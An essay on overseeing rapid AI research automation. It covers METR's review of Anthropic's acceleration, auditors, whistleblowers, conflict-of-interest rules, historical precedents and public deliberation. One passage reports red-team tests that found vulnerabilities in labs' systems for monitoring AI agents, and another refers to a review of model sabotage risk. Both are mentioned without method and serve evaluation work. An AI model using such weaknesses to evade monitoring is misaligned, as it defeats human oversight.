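METR's study of Anthropic shows how much an outsider can learn with good access. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR's staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 key employees. According to thezvi, who quotes METR's report at length, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, code output and surveys of individual teams. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration of AI research met METR often and did some of the analysis. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics,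 and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information METR had asked for.

The main published measure behind METR's twofold estimate was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It heard that AI helped mainly as an assistant to human researchers, and it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

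If the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, then the pace without AI would be about 1.2. Progress is therefore about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 ÷ 1.2).

This helps reconcile two statements that seem to conflict. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August, Anthropic did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, although it had become less confident of this. METR's doubling compares the present with the past, so both could be right if AI is speeding up research by less than a factor of two. An official who compared only the phrases "about double" and "not yet double" might wrongly conclude that somebody was lying.

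METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power for experiments, and saw no evidence of any that would stop further progress within 12 months. It wasn't confident in this conclusion because its view of bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### The redactions and the criticism

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted some material, but METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material, and the conclusions did depend on it. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of the report's opening, refers to a table of the key evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Infobae reported that METR acknowledged the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

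Some of the study's critics work for rival labs and have a stake in how Anthropic's progress looks, but the main technical objections can be judged regardless of who makes them, and METR raised several itself. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the change. METR also said it might have underestimated the acceleration, partly because some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, most but not all of the METR staff on the project agreed with the twofold figure.

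Other reviews have involved less secrecy. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, with access to the unredacted text and an internal team's draft critique. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Acceleration is probably harder to discuss in public because the evidence that best explains it could also help a competitor.

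Sam McCandlish's worry about giving other developers a roadmap is a much weaker reason to withhold the details from a few officials with security clearance than from the public. Congress could also demand the full text, and thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

One urgent question for officials would be whether Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that it had, based on her reading of the report and of Anthropic's safety policy. McCandlish promised an analysis of where the company stood. If Anthropic alone decides whether it has crossed the threshold, an auditor's disagreement has no formal effect.

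### From visits to embedded auditors

An embedded auditor works inside a company with continuing access to its systems and records. McCandlish distinguished METR's study from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has separately committed to. Continuing access matters because models change quickly. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, although Anthropic already had the more capable Mythos Preview.

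Even during a short stay, outsiders can find problems that a company has missed. METR's *Updates* describes two three-week tests of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. Both tests revealed new vulnerabilities.

Funding doesn't have to compromise an auditor's independence. METR, for example, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Access is a bigger problem, because a company that dislikes one report can refuse to cooperate with the next. Companies also pick their own auditors under the White House accord. Bodkin and colleagues, who include Gillian Hadfield, cite a proposal by Hadfield and Jack Clark for governments to license private regulators and require labs to submit to them. A licensing agency could go further and assign the auditors itself, so that no auditor would lose work by being strict.

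Auditors also create a security risk. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An auditor with continuing access to several labs would be a much more attractive target and need security nearly as strong as the labs' own.

### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed auditing whether the people responsible for AI-generated research understand it. They quote roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, who wrote that staff had little choice but to have one copy of the Astra model read another's output, and that people had still been reading the code a model generation or so earlier.

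In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and the people responsible explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. No single person has to know everything, but somebody on the team must understand each important part. The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process, and know the findings well. They don't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry fully can.

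If the team fails, it must stop developing that piece of work, and any release that depends on it, until the team fixes the problem. The team can appeal. After repeated failures, the unit loses permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards.

Auditors could detect widespread problems from a small sample. If staff didn't understand 10% of their contributions, an audit of 20 contributions chosen at random would have an 88% chance of including at least one they didn't understand (1 − 0.9^20). If the figure were 2%, the chance would be only 33%, so the method would often miss rare failures, and even one could be serious.

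The reporting metrics don't set a level at which a lab must stop, so Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits to provide one. The evidence for the audits is still indirect. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and they cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated advice more carefully. Neither finding shows that the audits would make AI safer. A team could fully understand a dangerous change, or rehearse its answers. Grading also requires judgement, and a company facing an expensive pause would have a strong incentive to pressure the auditor.

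### Whistleblowers, former insiders and secondees

Auditors may not know where to look, and an employee can tell them. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or senior colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates on any investigation.

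This protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models may be the first to see research accelerate but not qualify for protection. California's general whistleblower law covers more people, but mainly when they report suspected violations of law, and automating research quickly isn't illegal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in 2025, was drafted to protect employees and contractors more broadly.

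Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has an online tool for anonymous reports. Companies that sign the code of practice also promise not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. But most frontier-lab researchers work outside the EU, where European courts can do little for someone who loses a job for reporting.

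Former insiders have less to fear from a company than its current staff do, unless they signed a restrictive exit agreement. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing staff's vested equity if they criticised the company. It dropped these terms after journalists revealed them. In September 2024, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods, he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models. No company would have volunteered this, but his testimony described a lab he had already left. A committee that hears from a former insider should then ask the company what has changed.

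Secondments bring current knowledge into government. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits, but not from companies, so it's easier for an agency to borrow a professor than a lab engineer. In Britain, by contrast, the Guardian reported in 2011 that energy companies had lent at least 50 employees to government departments over four years. A secondee from a lab could design reporting forms or explain what a training log means, but shouldn't decide whether the lab has broken the rules if it is still paying their salary.

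### Rules on balance and conflicts of interest

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires most committees that advise the US government to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view they represent and the functions they perform. It also requires safeguards against inappropriate influence by special interests and opens most meetings to the public. Judges have disagreed about how far courts can enforce the balance requirement. In 2020, a federal judge ruled that a commission on policing had violated the requirement because all the members came from law enforcement. It also applies to the president's science council, whose first members came almost entirely from business.

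US ethics law treats committee members differently depending on whether they serve as individual experts or as representatives. Individual experts generally can't work on matters that affect their own finances. An exemption lets them discuss general policies that affect their employer in the same way as similar organizations, but it doesn't cover shares they own in that employer, so a lab scientist with a large shareholding would usually need a waiver. Representatives, who openly speak for an industry, aren't subject to most of these rules.

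The US National Academies, private bodies that write scientific reports for the government, publish the names of proposed committee members for comment. They can appoint someone with a conflict of interest only if the conflict is unavoidable and they disclose it promptly. A strong opinion isn't a conflict under their policy, but they balance it by appointing people with other views. If they appointed a professor who has campaigned for a slowdown, they would also need members who disagree. The same would apply to a lab employee with shares, who would also have a conflict to declare.

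The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) draws the same distinction. It accepts an author with an unresolved conflict of interest only if that person's contribution is unique and the panel can manage and disclose the conflict. Company scientists do take part; for example, Haroon Kheshgi of ExxonMobil was a lead author of the chapter on emissions pathways in the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. Outside experts can comment on drafts, and the IPCC publishes their comments with the authors' replies.

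Suppose a committee is deciding whether labs must report how much computing power their AI agents control, and wants help from a scientist who runs training at one of those labs. She should disclose her shares in the company, whether it approved her testimony, and which subjects she can't discuss. If she can't discuss the agents' computing budget, the committee will know to request those figures formally.

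Recusal, which means withdrawing from a decision, works less well for AI policy than for drug approvals. A scientist with a stake in one drug can withdraw when that drug comes up. But there are so few frontier AI labs that nearly every rule about them affects any given lab, so an adviser who works for one would have to withdraw from almost every decision.

A non-voting role makes more sense. She could give evidence on the record, answer written questions and check the draft for factual errors, then leave before the committee deliberates. The committee would publish her corrections with its replies, as the IPCC does. It should also hear from a scientist at a competing lab, who would be more likely to notice a convenient omission. The insider might still dominate the discussion if nobody else in the room knew enough to challenge her, so the academics on the committee need their own access.

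### What academics need

Academics who test commercial models can lose their accounts or face legal threats if they break the terms of service. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, in which companies would promise not to sue or suspend people who do safety research in good faith. Later that year, the US Copyright Office declined to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the federal ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought most of the obstacles had causes other than the ban.

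The EU's code of practice includes a safe harbour of this kind. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, and not to retaliate against them for testing models or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not misuse confidential user data, deliberately disrupt the service or use their findings to make threats. This helps with models on the market, but not with unreleased ones, which matter most for research automation.

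Academics are unlikely to match the labs' computing power. Britain's Isambard-AI, one of the most powerful public machines for AI research, has 5,448 specialised chips. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips. The two kinds of chip aren't directly comparable, but the deal would provide far more computing power in total.

Many useful tests cost far less than training a frontier model. Each agent in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues had $3,000 of model credits, so a hundred such runs would need $300,000 of credits, plus computing power for the experiments and time from expert graders. Governments could easily pay for this through programmes such as the US National AI Research Resource or the public computing cluster to be planned under California's SB 53. With public money, academics would also not have to ask a lab for credits to test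 its own model.

The EU's rules for social media are a precedent for giving outside researchers access to lab data. Under the Digital Services Act, national regulators vet researchers, and very large platforms must give them non-public data for approved studies of systemic risks. A similar rule for frontier labs could cover records like those METR used, such as spending on agents and the results of internal trials. Researchers would have to work in secure facilities, and the regulator, not the lab, would decide whether a redaction was justified. If the rule also covered unreleased models, university teams could test them.

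## Are insiders and academics enough?

Suppose lab insiders and academics, with full access to the records, agreed that fully automating AI research had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and would probably bring several major medical advances forward by years. A government still wouldn't know whether to allow it. Someone would have to decide whether the benefits justified the risk, and who should control the resulting systems. AI researchers' expertise doesn't give their opinions on those questions extra weight.

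OpenAI has conceded much of this. In September 2026, it wrote that whether and how to pursue rapid self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* The company didn't say who should make those choices.

### What expertise can settle

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. contrasts "tornado politics" with "abortion politics". When a tornado approaches, almost everyone wants to survive, so a good forecast largely settles what to do. People who disagree about abortion disagree about values, so more biological evidence won't settle it. Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007) describes these as two extremes, and AI research automation has elements of both. How fast a lab's models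 are improving is a factual question, but how much risk to accept and who should hold the power that automation brings are mostly questions of value.

Pielke's *Making sense of science in policy and politics* describes four roles for experts. A pure scientist stays out of policy, a science arbiter answers factual questions, an issue advocate argues for a preferred policy, and an honest broker sets out the available options and their consequences. Pielke warns against "stealth" advocates, who present a policy preference as a scientific finding. A lab scientist who testified that the data show regulation is unnecessary would be doing this, as would a professor who testified that the data show we must pause. Pielke thinks committees make better honest brokers than individuals, because any one person has biases and incomplete knowledge.

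Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, argue that earlier scholars had shown why technical decisions need more than credentialed scientists, but not where participation should stop. They propose including "experience-based experts", who have specialist knowledge without formal qualifications. One of their cases is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in northern England. After fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the hills there, government scientists overlooked things the farmers knew about local grazing. In AI, a contractor who checks machine-written code all day may know more than a professor about when human review fails.

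Collins and Evans also note that politics moves faster than scientific consensus, so governments have to choose their experts before anyone knows who is right. *The politics and policy of the Third Wave* (Collins, Weinel and Evans, 2010) advises answering as many technical questions as is reasonable, publicising the answers widely, and accepting that the final decision is always political.

### The case against a clean split

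Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, disputed this approach in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003). She argued that the public needs a say partly because somebody has to challenge how officials frame the questions they give to experts. Even a question that sounds purely technical, such as "How fast is research being automated?", requires someone to choose a measure and so decide what matters. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom to make a related criticism of Pielke. It argues that all analysis serves somebody's interests, so analysts should admit whose interests they serve and still help others solve the problem.

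Even a statistical test involves a value judgement. Suppose AI has sped up a lab, but the data are so noisy that the expected effect is only 1.5 times its standard error, a measure of the noise. An analyst who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm will miss the speed-up about 68% of the time, while one who accepts a 20% risk will miss it about 41% of the time. The better choice depends on whether a false alarm would do more harm than a missed speed-up, which can't be determined statistically.

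Safety thresholds raise the same problem. Rodriguez (2026) asks whether a model becomes dangerous when it can help someone break into one company's network, or only when it can take down a power grid on its own. Engineers can test for either ability, but choosing which one should be the threshold means deciding how much harm to tolerate. Each company currently sets its own thresholds and can change them.

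These objections show that no expert report is entirely neutral, but not that a public vote could establish how fast Anthropic's models improved in October. A sensible response is to keep the distinction but make experts state their choices, for example by reporting a result at both the 5% and 20% levels.

### What each further group would add

| Group | A decision it could improve | What it would add |
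|---|---|---|
| Economists | When to start extra support for displaced workers, and how to fund it | Estimates of how quickly progress in labs affects jobs and wages |
| Security specialists | How well a lab must protect a model before using it for research | Knowledge of how spies and criminals steal models |
| Lawyers | How to word a limit on automation | Definitions and penalties that would survive in court |
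| Civil society groups | Which harms labs must report | Cases that companies had no reason to count |
| Workers | How much notice and say staff get before AI takes over their tasks | First-hand knowledge of how automation changes a job |
| The public | How much risk of catastrophe to accept for faster progress | The judgement of people who would bear the risk |
| Countries without frontier labs | What an international slowdown should ask of them and offer them | Their own interests, and sometimes control over supplies |

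Some of these groups are already involved. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed the statement "We Must Act Now", which called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI to benefit society. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, objects that society appears in the statement only as a beneficiary. Economists can estimate how many jobs a policy would eliminate, but a truck driver may reasonably want a say in whether those losses are acceptable.

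Security specialists could help with the dispute over what METR may publish about Anthropic by judging whether a redacted detail would help a rival or a foreign government. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, and most academics have little experience with such questions.

Some countries without frontier labs may still have influence. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. A slowdown that relied on limiting computing power would probably need the cooperation of the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. Poorer countries lack this leverage but would share many of the risks. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance, which would give people in those countries a voice even when their governments have little power.

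### Atomic energy in 1946

The US government once asked a small group of industrial and academic experts to plan for a dangerous new technology. In January 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants to propose how the world should control atomic energy. Acheson (1946), in *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, lists them:

| Consultant | Position |
|---|---|
| David Lilienthal (chair) | Head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency |
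| Chester Barnard | President of New Jersey Bell Telephone |
| J. Robert Oppenheimer | Physicist at Caltech and the University of California |
| Charles Thomas | Vice-president and technical director of Monsanto |
| Harry Winne | Vice-president for engineering policy at General Electric |

Three of the five board members came from companies, including Monsanto, which was running a laboratory at Oak Ridge, one of the main atomic sites. The only academic, Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, so he was also a former insider. The board worked almost full-time for more than seven weeks and visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, according to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

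They proposed an international agency that would carry out the most dangerous activities itself and leave other research as free as possible. Acheson's committee thought an agency with only police powers offered little hope of security.

President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties that no country could veto, and the United States insisted on keeping its bombs until it was satisfied that the controls worked. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. The board had produced a serious technical proposal in under two months, but it had no authority over the politics and no Soviet members. Including Soviet members might not have helped, since Stalin wanted his own bomb.

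The comparison with AI fails in several ways. In 1946, the US government owned the bomb project and could show its consultants everything, while companies own today's frontier models. Bombs require uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track, but anyone who steals a model can copy it quickly. The consultants also planned for a technology that already worked, but today's advisers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

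### Recombinant DNA in 1975

In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. They feared creating a dangerous germ by accident, and researchers had already paused some experiments. Attendance was by invitation. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, the 153 participants included 16 journalists and four lawyers, and the rest were scientists. Nobody represented ethics, ecology, epidemiology or public-interest groups. Cobb (2025) notes in *Money and murder* that some participants did represent companies and government agencies.

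The narrow membership suited the narrow task of identifying biological hazards and designing precautions. The lawyers warned that less sympathetic outsiders would step in if researchers didn't take the lead, according to WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*. The participants agreed on safety measures, and the conference led to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines of 1976, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia.

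The NIH committee that oversaw the guidelines originally had only scientists. In 1978, Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, ordered it to add people from outside science. The new committee had 25 members, about a third of them non-scientists. According to the National Library of Medicine, Paul Berg, who had helped organise Asilomar, was among the scientists who protested that laypeople wouldn't understand the issues.

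The committee kept working. The NIH made a major revision to the guidelines in December 1978 and then revised them about every three months for a time. This is evidence against the fear that the public members would halt its work, though it doesn't prove that they improved the decisions.

Asilomar is a weaker model for AI than its reputation suggests. The NIH could enforce its guidelines because it paid for the research. Congress never extended them to private companies, although many firms submitted their work voluntarily. Frontier labs don't depend on government grants, so similar guidelines would bind them only if a law required it or the labs agreed. They also face stronger commercial pressure than most biologists did in 1975, a year before the biotechnology company Genentech was founded. Special laboratories and weakened bacteria gave biologists a fairly clear way to contain the hazard,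 but nobody has an equally reliable method for advanced AI.

### Polls on the pace of AI

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. In an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said this, while 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found nearly the same share in February, 63%, with 16% unsure.

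It's harder to tell what people would give up for a slower pace. In spring 2026, 83% of respondents supported slowing the development of AGI until people understood the risks better, according to *AI Governance*, by the nonprofit Fathom. When Fathom asked about international coordination to manage the slowdown, opinion split almost evenly. Support fell further when Fathom added that the United States would lose some control over its own AI decisions. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that Americans rated US dominance in AI as very important but preferred that multinational bodies and public-private partnerships govern it.

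CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that Americans want to slow AI down but also want the United States to develop it faster than China. Both would be possible if China slowed down too, but poll respondents don't have to work out how that could happen, or what they would choose if it didn't. They answer alone, usually within seconds, and nobody challenges them. In deliberation, people first hear evidence, question experts and discuss the trade-offs with others who disagree.

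Polls also complicate the democratic argument for wider participation. Fathom found that 71% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, compared with 61% for technology companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. This could mean that the public wants experts to decide, or that people trust experts' knowledge but still want a say, as a patient can trust a doctor's diagnosis and still want to choose the treatment. Fathom's question doesn't separate the two. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28% of voters said the industry should oversee AI, 26% chose state governments and 24% chose Congress.

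### What happens when people deliberate

A citizens' assembly brings together a small group of randomly selected residents, who hear from experts and make recommendations. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information and time for discussion, then survey them again. A control group that doesn't deliberate helps show whether the discussion changed people's minds or opinion was shifting anyway.

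In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a deliberative poll on AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they read briefing materials, questioned experts and talked in small groups. They favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medicine and finance, but were open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. These answers are more useful to a regulator than a simple yes or no because they state the conditions under which participants would accept riskier uses.

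Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, were partners in the project. Outside academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials, which reduces the risk of bias, but the companies still had an interest in the answers. *Deliberation and AI Optimism* (Arnesen, Tai and Serban) reports that earlier research found deliberative polling can make people more optimistic about AI. This could be because participants are better informed, or because the information they receive was selected to favour AI. A control group can show that the process had an effect, but not which of these explanations is right. Critics of AI should therefore help write the briefing materials.

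Some evidence suggests that participants respond to good arguments. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that when people expressed support for a proposal during discussion, group opinion tended to move the same way afterwards. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but not when their arguments were novel. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that good justifications caused the change.

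Whether anyone acts on the results varies a lot. Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* describes how 144 people in Britain, in 18 small groups, assessed two AI tools for public services. The developers of both tools accepted all the recommendations, according to Nesta's *Public AI assurance*. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 randomly selected EU citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, AI and related subjects, but the Commission promised only that these would inform its work. Landemore notes that Anthropic used principles from about 1,000 Americans to train an experimental model in 2023, and that this made the model less biased in some areas. But a small internal team, advised by a few outside experts, wrote the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026.

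None of these exercises seems to have asked how fast labs should automate AI research. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* was about a Colorado law on decision-making algorithms. It involved 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. A German state assembly discussed AI in elderly care and proposed a chatbot, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026). Laypeople can give usable advice about products and services, but it is unknown whether they could do so about an intelligence explosion, on which experts themselves disagree.

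Assemblies are also too small to measure public opinion. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a Swiss assembly whose 40 members produced 20 proposals. Even if the members were a random sample, a vote among them would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The organisers also surveyed 734 residents, which is a better way to measure how common a view is.

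### Speed, secrets and diluted expertise

Wider participation takes time, and AI is moving fast. The EU panel took three months. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, they now progress as much in three months as they once did in six. A lab could easily replace a model before an assembly had finished judging it.

Landemore proposes consulting the public in three tiers. AI models would first survey huge numbers of people about what they want from AI and draft a statement within months. Live online deliberation would then improve the draft, and national and global assemblies could later amend or replace it. This would be fast, but the labs' own models would summarise the public's views about the labs. Landemore acknowledges that the models are not neutral, citing an analysis by *The Economist* in which many showed more extreme values than the average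 person in any of 88 countries.

It is better to consult people before an emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends that assemblies set limits on emergency powers in advance and later review how officials used them, while specialists diagnose the incident. For example, a law might let a minister halt large training runs for up to 60 days if auditors found a lab's models improving at more than four times their historical pace. Experts would design the measurement, and an assembly could advise beforehand on the 60-day limit and on how many false alarms would be tolerable.

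Secrecy is a more serious problem, because every additional person with access to a lab's methods could leak them. Acheson's committee faced this problem in 1946 and proposed releasing information in stages. It estimated that the first stage might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year, and judged that acceptable. For AI, a few security-cleared reviewers could see the raw records, a wider expert panel could see each lab's figures, and a citizens' assembly could see the estimated pace, its uncertainty and the likely consequences. Assembly members can say how much risk they would accept without knowing how a lab trains its models.

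A drawback of tiered access is that people on the lower tiers must trust the summaries they receive. The cleared reviewers should therefore include sceptics and people from outside the industry, who can say publicly if a summary is misleading, without revealing what it leaves out.

Berg's worry about laypeople is strongest when every member votes on every question. A truck driver's vote wouldn't improve an estimate of training efficiency, and a physicist's vote on acceptable risk should count no more than the driver's. Separate votes on technical questions and questions of value would keep lay votes from weakening the technical estimate. They would also make it harder for scientists to settle questions of value just because everyone else deferred to them.
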